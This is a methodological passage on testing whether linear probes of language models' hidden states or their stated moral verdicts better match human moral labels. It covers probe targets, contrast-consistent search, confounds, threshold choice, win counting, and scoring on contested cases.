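Researchers have trained probes on moral material with four kinds of target, and a "disagreement" with the verdict means something different for each.

| Training target | What the probe estimates | What a disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | How people would judge the case | The model's answer departs from a human judgment that its hidden states help predict |
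| The model's own forced choice | Which side the model would pick if it had to | The model answers differently in two settings |
| Category of moral content | Whether the case concerns care, fairness and so on | Nothing, because a category takes no side |
| Consistency between a statement and its opposite | Where the statement falls on the strongest contrast in the data | It depends on what that contrast is |

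Human labels are the right target for testing whether the probe or the verdict matches people more often. For contested cases, the label should be the share of people on each side, or at least not a forced yes or no. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a single probe on both maths solutions and political value claims, with a target of 0.5 for every value claim.

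A probe trained on the model's own choices has no information about what people think. Pradhan and colleagues built one to study advice, keeping all prompts about the same question together when they divided the data. They caution that the choice it predicts is a behavior and not a belief. If such a probe disagrees with the forced-choice verdict it was trained to predict, the probe has made an error.

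Category probes can help explain disagreements, for example by showing that most concern fairness, but a reading of "fairness" can't contradict a verdict of "acceptable". *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such probe, which predicts a mixture of five ethical frameworks. Category probes also vary in quality. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), the best linear probe explained 26% of the variation in how people sort moral content along ten dimensions.

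### Probing without labels: CCS and PA-CCS

The fourth target comes from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022 that fits a probe without labels. The researcher appends "Yes" and "No" to each statement and fits the probe so that the two scores are opposite and at least one is near 0. For each statement, the fitting procedure minimizes

(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two scores of 0.5 are perfectly consistent but give 0.25, because the second term penalizes uncertain scores. The formula doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so a researcher needs outside information to decide.

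Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended the method to pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Their version, polarity-aware CCS (PA-CCS), scores each statement once with "Yes" and once with "No", then summarizes the four scores for each pair with two measures.

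The contradiction index (CI) is high when the probe treats the two statements alike:

CI = p(safe, yes) · p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) · p(harmful, no)

Polar consistency (PC) measures whether accepting the safe statement gets the same score as rejecting the harmful one, and whether rejecting the safe statement gets the same score as accepting the harmful one. It is the average of the two squared differences, so its best value is 0, and it becomes negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions favor different statements. Sadiekh and colleagues give the first three rows below as illustrations, and the last follows from the formulas.

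| Pattern | Safe, yes | Safe, no | Harmful, yes | Harmful, no | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favors the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favors the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Inconsistent | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first two patterns are opposites, yet they score almost the same on both measures. PA-CCS therefore shows whether a probe separates the statements consistently, but a researcher has to look at the four scores to see which statement the probe favors.

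Sadiekh and colleagues applied PA-CCS to 16 models with up to nine billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.27 and CI by 0.32 on average, while switching between two ways of writing genuine pairs changed them by 0.03 and 0.07. So the measures depend on the meaning of the negation. However, the comparison excludes cases where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with less than 62.5% accuracy, and computing that accuracy requires labels. They also warn that PA-CCS scores are not true probabilities, so a score of 0.9 is not comparable to a verdict probability of 0.9.

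A deeper problem is that the probe may find the wrong contrast. A supervised probe only needs the feature to exist, while an unsupervised one needs it to be the most salient difference in the data (*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, 2025). Canavan and colleagues tested this with political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the labels from CCS and nearly every other method matched political leaning better than accuracy.

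When tested on a mixture of maths solutions and political value claims, the unsupervised methods were about as confident about the values as about the maths, though they should have been confident only about the maths. A confident score from an unsupervised probe is therefore no sign that a moral question is settled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that CCS also needs training data with clear positive and negative cases, and contested moral questions don't provide them.

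### Moral judgment, cue word or topic

Even with good labels, a probe can respond to something that merely accompanies moral judgment. Liga and colleagues studied 14 models to test whether a part of the model that seems moral responds to moral content, to judgment by any norm, or to the word "morally" in the prompt.

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed: 80 moral pairs, 107 about prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and 40 about how good a thing or situation is. The researchers gave the models each pair with and without the word "morally". They had set their main hypotheses and analyses before running any model on the new pairs.

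In each model they had already picked out ten attention heads that seemed devoted to morality. If so, these heads should account for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs, such as those about theft, than on pairs about other norms, such as rudeness. To measure a head's effect, they copied its output from a run on the better version of a pair into a run on the worse version and recorded how far the answer moved. The ten heads' share was the same for both kinds of pairs when the prompt contained "morally" (a ratio of 1.00) and slightly smaller for moral pairs when it didn't (0.90).

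The researchers computed the average difference in hidden states between the better and worse versions of the non-moral pairs. Adding this single direction to the hidden state shifted moral judgments too, in all 14 models. A probe trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable acts may therefore detect a general representation of good and bad. Its score can still be compared with a verdict, but a conflict between them would not be evidence of a specifically moral representation. Running the probe on pairs about manners or prudence would show how general it is.

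Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few learned features, to look for features that separate moral from neutral prompts. They found 91 in a single layer of one small Llama model, but these features mostly responded to the last word of the prompt. Their average activation on moral prompts was 0.150 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.007 when "typically" replaced that word. On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the prompt ended in "morally". A probe trained on moral and neutral prompts with different endings can likewise learn to detect the ending instead of the moral content.

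The study also gives a reason to use the same format for the probe's prompts and the verdict. The ten heads mattered in all the formats where the answer was an evaluative word. But when the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B", only six or seven of the 14 were affected more by removing these heads than by removing any of the random sets. A probe developed on sentences ending in "is morally" may therefore track a model's A-or-B choices less well.

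Topic is harder to rule out, because stories on some topics mostly describe wrong acts. Suppose annotators call 90 of 100 stories about taking things "wrong" and 90 of 100 stories about giving things "acceptable". A probe that detects only the topic gets 180 of the 200 right. But it gives nearly the same score to "I took my neighbor's ladder without asking" and "I took my neighbor's ladder after asking".

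In a disagreement study, such a probe would give confident but wrong scores on the 20 exceptions, so a model that judged them correctly would seem to contradict its own hidden states. If most disagreements are unusual cases for their topic, the probe is the first thing to suspect.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) studies mathematical statements using three checks that also apply to moral ones. It leaves a whole topic out of training and tests on that topic, trains the same classifier on word counts alone, and compares statements that differ as little as possible.

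Liga and colleagues also tested 23 "twins", in which the scenario stays the same and only the person affected changes. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time, so it wasn't relying on the topic alone. But it predicted which category a scenario belonged to, not whether the action was wrong, so a probe for right and wrong needs its own version of the test.

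### Setting confidence thresholds

To sort cases into confident and uncertain ones, a researcher needs a threshold for the probe and another for the verdict. A researcher who chooses them after seeing the results can easily produce an interesting category. It is safer to divide the scenarios into three sets, fit the probe on the first, choose the thresholds on the second and count the categories on the third.

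Suppose the second set gives these results:

| Probability of the favored side | Probe matches human label | Verdict matches human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 64% | 58% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 76% | 63% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 91% | 74% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 97% | 92% |

If "confident" means matching people at least 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.8 for the probe and 0.9 for the verdict. Using 0.8 for both would count a verdict at 0.85 as confident, even though verdicts at that score match people less than 90% of the time.

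If the probe gives "unacceptable" 0.82 and the verdict gives "acceptable" 0.87, small changes in the thresholds can put the case in any of four categories.

| Probe threshold | Verdict threshold | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Confident contradiction |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | Confabulated verdict (only the verdict is confident) |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | Hedged verdict (only the probe is confident) |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Both uncertain |

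The third row uses the thresholds from the second set, but "hedged" is an odd word for a verdict with a probability of 0.87. It would make more sense to use "hedged" only for refusals and verdicts with a probability below about 0.6, and to leave the verdicts in between unclassified.

Human labels are also an imperfect basis for setting the verdict's threshold. A model may match people only 74% of the time because it is unsure, or because it firmly disagrees with them. An alternative is to call a verdict confident if it stays the same when the question is reworded. To test this without circularity, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimated a model's uncertainty about a post from runs 2 to 15 and used only run 1 to check whether the verdict flipped when they altered the post. This approach also works for contested questions, which have no correct label.

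Estimating the verdict's probability by sampling takes many samples. If five of six answers are "acceptable", the estimate is 0.83, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.996, which is too wide to show whether the model is confident.

### Checklist

- Ask for the verdict by forced choice in every balanced form, and again in free text with "no clear commitment" as a possible outcome.
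- Save the exact prompt, option order and letter meanings with each answer.
- Report the pull of the answer format next to the average verdict.
- State what the probe's training labels were, and run the probe on the same prompts that produced the verdict.
- Test the probe on minimal pairs and left-out topics, and compare it with a classifier that sees only word counts.
- Use separate scenarios for fitting the probe, choosing thresholds and counting categories.
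- Move each threshold by 0.05 and count again.

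## Counting which side matches the human labels

When the human label has two sides, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", exactly one of the probe and the verdict matches it on every case where they disagree. On the remaining cases they match together or miss together, which adds equally to both accuracies. The difference in accuracy therefore comes entirely from the disagreement subset:

probe accuracy − verdict accuracy = (probe wins − verdict wins) / all cases

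A disagreement counts for the probe if the probe matches the human label, and for the verdict otherwise. The formula requires both readings on the same cases, and each reading has to fall on one side, so refusals and probabilities of exactly 0.5 should be counted separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a probe matches the human label on 88% of 1,000 cases, the verdict matches on 84%, and the two disagree on 120. The probe has 40 more matches overall, so it must also have 40 more among the disagreements. It therefore matches the human label on 80 of them, and the verdict matches on the other 40.

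| | Verdict matches | Verdict misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe matches** | 800 | 80 | 880 |
| **Probe misses** | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| **Total** | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Other counts would fit the same accuracies, as in Casper's example of a five-point gap. The probe could match the human label in all of 40 disagreements, or in 160 of 280 (57%).

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the disagreements. If neither reading were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss and the expected split would be 60 to 60. The test statistic is

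(80 − 40)² / (80 + 40) = 13.3

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance in 5% of studies, and a value of at least 13.3 in about 3 out of 10,000. The same two accuracies would give a statistic of only 5.7 if there were 280 disagreements, split 160 to 120.

The test assumes that the cases are independent, but many moral datasets contain near-duplicates. A probe that matches the human label on one version of a scenario will tend to do so on the others, so 120 disagreements may carry no more information than 60 unrelated ones. Resampling whole groups of related scenarios, rather than single cases, gives a more realistic margin of error.

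Small datasets also limit what a count can show. If a probe truly matches the human labels in 60% of disagreements, a researcher needs about 190 disagreements for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it matches them in two out of three, about 70 are enough. At the disagreement rate in the example, the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios in MoralChoice would produce about 80 disagreements.

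A verdict can be accurate overall and still match people on fewer than half of the cases where it disagrees with the probe. The verdict in the example matches people on 84% of all cases but on only 33% of these disagreements. The verdict's and the probe's match rates on the disagreements always add up to 100%, so even an excellent verdict will fall below 50% if the probe is slightly better.

### Wins that come from the cut-off

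A researcher can learn more by splitting the wins according to which side the verdict took. The 120 disagreements might divide like this:

| | Probe wins | Verdict wins |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "acceptable", probe "unacceptable" | 72 | 18 |
| Verdict "unacceptable", probe "acceptable" | 8 | 22 |

The verdict is milder than the probe in three quarters of these disagreements, and in those cases it usually differs from the human label. When the verdict is harsher, it usually matches the label. This suggests that the model may answer "unacceptable" too rarely, even if its probabilities rank the cases well. If so, moving the cut-off between the two answers might remove many of the cases where only the probe matches the label.

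Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case of this in logic. They gave 1,200 candidate conclusions to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Half were valid, and half had been altered so that they no longer followed from the premises. The model answered YES every time and so scored 50%. A probe scored 90% on logical structures that were not in its training data.

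Most of that information was also present in the model's output. The researchers subtracted the model's raw score for NO from its raw score for YES. This margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the probe. But the margin was always positive, even for invalid conclusions. When they moved the cut-off from zero, again fitting it on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%. The cut-off therefore accounted for 31 of the 40 percentage points by which the probe had beaten the model's answers.

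Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 82%. In an eight-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

The margin helps to diagnose why a probe beats the answers:

- If the margin ranks the cases well, the cut-off is at fault.
- If the probe ranks them well and the margin does not, the information is in the hidden states but does not reach the output.
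- If neither does, a linear probe has nothing to recover. Villuri and colleagues found this when the model had to track long paths through a grid (AUC of 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe).

Researchers can run the same check in a moral study, using the margin between "unacceptable" and "acceptable". They choose a cut-off on separate cases and count the probe's wins again. This gives the verdict some of the help that the probe already got from its labeled examples, and only the remaining wins need an explanation based on hidden states.

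Researchers can also set the cut-off without using more labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a study of how often two models accept the same false claim, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) adjusted each model's outputs to accept as many factual claims as the model's probe did. After the adjustment, the outputs of two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while their probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because each was more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors.

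A win count leaves out the 80 cases in the worked example where neither the probe nor the verdict matches the label. If the two made errors independently, at rates of 12% and 16%, they would both be wrong in only about 19 cases in 1,000. Most of the 80 must have some common cause, which could be an unusual scenario, a questionable label or a bias in the model.

### When people are split

Counting wins makes sense when nearly everyone agrees on the label. But suppose 60% of people call an act wrong and 40% do not. A probe score of 0.9 for "wrong" matches the majority, so it would win against any verdict of "not wrong". A hedged verdict of 0.5 favors neither side, so it cannot win, even though it is closer than 0.9 to the human share of 0.6.

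Log loss takes this into account. For each person, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the side that person chose, so a low probability for a common answer costs a lot. Averaged over the 60% and the 40%, the losses are:

hedge at 0.5: −0.6 ln 0.5 − 0.4 ln 0.5 = 0.69

probe at 0.9: −0.6 ln 0.9 − 0.4 ln 0.1 = 0.98

A lower loss is better, and the lowest possible value is 0.67, for a prediction of 0.6. Nearly all of the probe's loss (0.92 of the 0.98) comes from the 40% of people whose answer it gave a probability of only 0.1. The hedge also scores better than the probe on the Brier score, which averages squared errors (0.25 against 0.33).

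The result depends on how divided people are:

| Share calling the act wrong | Log loss of 0.9 | Log loss of 0.5 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

A score of 0.9 does better than a hedge once about 73% of people agree with it. The creators of the commonsense part of ETHICS kept only cases with high agreement, so a confident probe will rarely do worse than a hedge there unless it favors the wrong side. It will often do worse than a hedge on contested dilemmas.

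*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for such scoring in general, on the grounds that when annotators disagree systematically, the distribution of their votes is a far better estimate of the right target than any single vote. However, a group that is firmly split and a group whose members are all undecided can produce the same share of votes for each label.

With few annotators, the share is also noisy. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying, had five labels per comment. It notes that even a model that perfectly predicted how the whole pool of annotators would split could not exactly match five sampled labels. If 60% of a large population call an act wrong, the majority of five random people will say otherwise about 32% of the time, and the share among the five will differ from 0.6 by 0.17 on average. With five annotators,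 a gap of 0.05 between a probe and a verdict on a single case is therefore meaningless, though a consistent gap over hundreds of cases can be meaningful.

The same study suggests recalibrating scores before deciding which side matches the human labels better. A 12-parameter correction applied to the trained model's predictions brought their average distance from the annotators' distribution to 0.233, where 0 is a perfect match. Also training the model on that distribution lowered the distance only to 0.228. Similarly, a probe that gives 0.9 whenever people split 60 to 40 may rank moral cases correctly and only need its scores moved closer to 0.5.

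A study should report both how close predictions are to the share of people who chose a label and whether they are less certain on items that divide people more. A probe could beat a verdict on one of these measures and lose on the other. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives an example with two items, which 33% and 40% of people label positive. One model predicts 0.40 and 0.33, and another predicts 0.15 and 0.40. The first is closer on average, but only the second is less certain about the item that divides people more.

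*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) groups real moral dilemmas by how much people agreed about them and asks models to answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable". With these groups, a researcher could count how often the verdict or the readout matches the human label on dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees, and compare their log loss on the others.

### Who wins on questions with known answers

Liu and colleagues found their probes more accurate overall than the models' answers, but in later work on disagreements, neither has been consistently more accurate. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, two large models that write out long reasoning before they answer. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers used a probe to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, and also cut the reasoning short to make the model answer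 immediately.

When the forced answer and the probe disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the forced answer was right more often. The gap was clear on general knowledge questions, though it shrank as the reasoning went on, and it was small on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS, the probe was right more often on general knowledge questions, and the forced answer was right more often on science questions. The researchers trained the probes only on general knowledge questions and suggest that poor transfer may explain the science result.

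This study counts a reading as right if it predicted the model's own final answer, which may be wrong. With four options, both readings can be wrong when they disagree, so their wins may not add up to the number of disagreements. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the science questions, both were wrong about 40% of the time.

Which side matches the labels more often also depends on the kind of probe. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which pools information from many tokens, reached 88% on general knowledge for DeepSeek-R1. An ordinary linear probe on a single token reached 32%, barely above chance, so when it disagreed with the forced answer, the forced answer would usually have been right. The comparison can also favor the probes, because forcing an answer in the middle of a thought is an unnatural way to question a model. In the smallest model tested, the probes were clearly more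 accurate than the forced answers.

For moral questions, the probe reading and the verdict should come from the same stage of reasoning. If the reading is taken at the end of the question and the verdict comes after ten paragraphs of argument, a disagreement may only show that the model's answer changed in between.

#### A score that combines agreement and confidence

Instead of asking which reading wins, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used disagreement to predict when a model is wrong. Their models read eight pairs of nouns and action words, then 64 random tokens, and had to give the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs were new in every trial, so the models could not have learned them in training. The researchers gave each trial a signed score:

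c = probe confidence × (+1 if probe and output agree, −1 if they disagree)

A probe confidence of 0.9 stays 0.9 if the model's output agrees with the probe and becomes −0.9 if it doesn't. When the trials are sorted from lowest to highest, the list starts with the trials where the probe most confidently contradicts the output. The output is most likely to be wrong in those trials.

Across 16 models, this score separated right from wrong outputs better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUC 0.079 higher. The probe's confidence without the sign added almost nothing (0.003), because a probe can be confident and right while the output is wrong. The score's advantage over the entropy of the output probabilities was only 0.025, and its confidence interval included zero. Output entropy is therefore the better first method to try for finding doubtful moral verdicts, since it doesn't require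 a probe.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also measured how often the probe was right when the output was wrong. They chose the probe's layer on separate trials to avoid picking one that did best on the test by chance. The median across models was 29%, well above the 12.5% expected from naming one of the eight words at random, but in the typical model the probe was still wrong on most of the trials the output got wrong.

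On a two-sided moral question, this measure can mislead on its own. The probe in the worked example matches the label on 80 of the 160 cases that the verdict gets wrong, but a coin toss would match about as many. However, the probe contradicts only 40 of the 840 correct verdicts, while a coin toss would contradict about 420.

#### Another model's hidden states as a control

A probe can also match the human labels more often than the model's verdict does because the text of a case is enough to predict the label, and not because of anything particular to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used other models to control for this. They tested whether a model's hidden states contain special information about whether its own answer will be correct. For each of three models with seven to nine billion parameters, they trained one probe on the model's own hidden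 states and others on the hidden states of other models, all to predict whether that same model's answers were correct.

On the full test sets, a peer's hidden states usually predicted whether the model would answer correctly about as well as the model's own did. But the models tended to succeed on the same questions, about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions the peer would get right. To remove this effect, the researchers tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

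On those questions, a probe of the model's own hidden states did slightly but consistently better than the best peer probe for facts, closing about 5% of the gap between the peer probe and a perfect score. It had no advantage for mathematics. All the probes did much worse on those questions than on the full test sets, which the researchers attribute to greater uncertainty when the models differ.

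They trained on all the questions and tested only on the disagreements. If they had also trained only on the disagreements, a peer's probe could have predicted whether the peer would succeed and then reversed that prediction, because on those questions one model always fails when the other succeeds. A moral study would have the same problem if it trained a probe only on cases where the model's verdict differs from the human label. The probe could match every label by detecting the coming verdict and predicting the opposite.

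These disagreements are between two models rather than between a probe and a verdict, but the control is easy to adapt. Suppose a probe on model A matches the human labels in 80 of the 120 cases where it disagrees with A's verdict. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on model B's hidden states and scores it on those 120 cases. If it also matches about 80 of the labels, a probe on any capable model would have done as well, and the first probe's score is no evidence of a judgment that A in particular encodes but does not state.

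### Why 98.2% and 45.1% cannot be subtracted

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, 400 descriptions of patients and messages from patients. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard that required action. The model flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%) in its replies. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. The researchers subtract 45.1 from 98.2 and describe the result as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

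The AUROC measures how well the scores rank hazardous cases above harmless ones, so it depends on both kinds of case and needs no cut-off. The detection rate (or sensitivity) is the share of hazards flagged at one particular cut-off, and harmless cases don't affect it. A model that flags every message has a detection rate of 100% and an AUROC of 50%. The probe could have an AUROC of 98.2% and a detection rate of 45.1% if someone set its cut-off too high.

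The study's numbers allow a fair comparison by accuracy. The model's replies were right in 65 hazardous and 216 harmless cases, or 281 of 400 (70%), while the probe was right in 385 (96%). The gap is 104 cases, or 26 points, about half of the reported gap. Since the probe was wrong in only 15 cases, the replies can have been right in at most 15 of the disagreements, so the probe was right in at least 89% of them.

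Part of the remaining gap arises because the researchers searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and so missed those that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9%. If the better search flagged no additional harmless cases, the replies' accuracy would rise to 80%.

The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazardous. The other 200 were real messages, and only 12 of those were hazardous. A classifier that simply called every physician-written case hazardous would be right 80% of the time. A probe on the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, already reached 95.5%. Both facts suggest that much of the signal is in the wording. Testing the probe separately on each source would show how much of its advantage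 remains.

Win counts are just as useful for judging attempts to correct a model. Basu and colleagues added a direction to the model's hidden states pointing from missed hazards toward detected ones. At the highest strength, the model detected 19 of the 79 hazards it had previously missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had previously detected, a net gain of 15. At a tenth of that strength, it gained five and lost five, and a random direction did about as well. These counts leave out any new false alarms among the 256 harmless cases.

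Ravulapalli and colleagues had better results with a direction chosen separately for each trial. They steered the hidden state toward the probe's reading only when the probe and the output disagreed. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 17 percentage points on average. In the model with the most side effects, however, the steering made 36% of the previously correct answers wrong.

### What is known for moral labels

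No published study seems to report how often a probe and a stated verdict disagree on moral cases and which of them matches the human label when they do. The existing evidence is indirect.

The closest study is by Pradhan and colleagues. When users asked the model Ministral for advice on public policy and mentioned which way they leaned, its replies followed that lean almost perfectly. A probe on the same prompts still identified the side Ministral would choose for itself, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%. A probe trained on one framing of the request also worked on the other two. This is good evidence that hidden states can predict a side the reply doesn't take. But the researchers scored the probe against the model's own choice, so the study does not show whether people would agree with the probe or with the advice.

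#### Better elicitation without a probe

A probe may match the human labels more often than the model's verdicts do because the prompt drew out the model's judgment poorly. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested internal coherence maximization (ICM), which uses only a model's output probabilities and no human labels. ICM gives a few cases random labels, then adds and revises labels step by step, mostly keeping changes that make each label easier for the model to predict from the others. It also penalizes contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

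The researchers applied ICM to models that had not yet received any training to follow instructions. On samples of 1,024 cases from each part of ETHICS, it matched the human labels far more often than the same models' answers to a direct prompt:

| Model | Part of ETHICS | Direct prompt | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonsense | 65% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | Commonsense | 67% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Utilitarian | 52% | 60% |
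| Mistral 7B | Utilitarian | 49% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Utilitarian | 76% | 82% |

Gains of this size could change the result of a win count. In 1,000 cases, a hypothetical probe on Llama 3.1 8B that matched 88% of the commonsense labels would have 230 net wins over the prompted answers but only 20 over the ICM labels. Similarly, the utilitarian probe that Xu and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B reached 84%, only two points above the ICM result for the similar Llama 3.1 70B. The two studies used different samples and model versions, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

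Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning abilities, but there may be a more modest explanation. ICM labels each case alongside many others, so the model can pick up a consistent standard for what counts as "clearly wrong", much as models did from the worked examples in the logic study. ETHICS has also been public since 2020, so the models may have seen some of its labels in training. Whichever explanation is right, a weak answer to a single prompt is a poor estimate of what the model can output, and a probe that beats that answer has not necessarily found anything hidden.

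#### Graded labels are harder to recover

A probe that predicts two-sided labels accurately may still miss finer moral distinctions. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* tested this with crowd-sourced judgments of everyday actions. It scored each action on ten categories, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. A higher score meant a more typical example of the category, so a killing would score higher on harm than a slap.

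Linear probes on 23 models predicted all ten numbers. The best probe explained only 26% of the variation in human judgments (R² = 0.26). On the easiest pair of categories, care and harm, the highest R² was 0.34.

These low values may partly reflect the labels. The researchers used judgments from single annotators, and no probe can predict one person's quirks, so the highest achievable R² is below 1 by an unknown amount. Still, the low values give reason not to treat a probe score as a measure of how wrong people think an act is. A probe could correctly identify which of two acts people condemn more but contain little information about how much more they condemn it.

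The researchers also trained four of the models on human moral judgments with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one of two answers. The models' accuracy in judging new actions quickly rose to between 69% and 78%, but the pattern of similarities among their hidden states, which the researchers compared with the pattern in human judgments, hardly changed. If a probe matches the human labels better than the verdict does, such training could reverse that with little change in how the hidden states are organized. This is still untested, because the study did not compare probes with verdicts before and after the training.

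## Confident verdicts when the probe is uncertain

When a model confabulates an answer to a factual question, the answer is confident and wrong while the probe is uncertain. Suppose instead that a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "acceptable" for helping a terminally ill mother die, and a probe fitted to human labels assigns it 0.55. People disagree about this case, so nobody can show that the model is wrong. The probe's uncertainty may be exactly right, if 55% of people would accept the act.

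The working definition of a confabulated verdict does not require an error, so it covers this example, but the example is not evidence that the model made anything up. A stricter definition would also require that nothing stable in the case supports the verdict, which is the nearest equivalent to the verdict being wrong. Under this definition, a verdict on a contested case is confabulated if it also changes sides when a researcher changes the question without changing anything morally relevant. A verdict that survives such changes has some consistent basis, perhaps a rule such as "do not kill", whether or not the probe detects it.

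### Changing the question but not the case

To run the test, a researcher keeps the scenario fixed and varies the order of the options, the answer words and the wording of the question. Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.95 when asked whether it approves of helping the mother to die, and "yes" with probability 0.90 when asked whether it opposes this. Both answers are confident, but they contradict each other.

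Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the test needs a baseline. When Huang sent identical prompts again days or weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 85.6%. Flips count as evidence only if they happen more often than they do with identical prompts. Repeating the prompt can't replace rewording it, because when the models rated the same dilemma on different numerical scales, chance differences between repeats typically explained only about 10% of the variation between question forms.

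The changes must also leave out anything that could reasonably matter to the verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) started from 302 of the high-ambiguity MoralChoice dilemmas and deliberately made changes that matter to people, such as replacing a stranger with a family member. In most of the 22 models, these changes made breaking a moral rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely, and a survey of 132 people found average shifts of 8 to 12 points in the same direction. A verdict that changes for such a reason is responding to the details of the case. Other changes are harder to classify. Adding "terrified screams" to a description leaves the outcome the same, but whether the screams should count is a moral question.

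If the question comes after the scenario, the hidden state at the scenario's last token is the same in every version of the prompt, because later tokens cannot affect it. A probe at that token gives one score per case, and any difference between the verdicts must arise later. The probe may miss an evaluation that the model makes only once it reaches the question. However, Liga and colleagues found that the attention heads behind moral verdicts also matter in prompts that do not ask for a judgment.

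### How far question format moves a verdict

Huang's study is the most thorough application of this kind of test. It uses 20 dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying. The ten models answered them in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, producing 1.35 million responses. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

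Each dilemma has one action that follows cost-benefit reasoning and one that follows a moral rule. A model's stance is its average acceptability rating for the first minus its average rating for the second, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows how strongly the question format pulled the answers, where 1 is the maximum. Positive numbers are pulls toward "yes", toward the option printed first, or toward affirming whatever the question proposes. The total is the pull in questions that print "yes" first, which is the sum of the word and position pulls.

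| Model and reasoning | Total | Word | Position | Affirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

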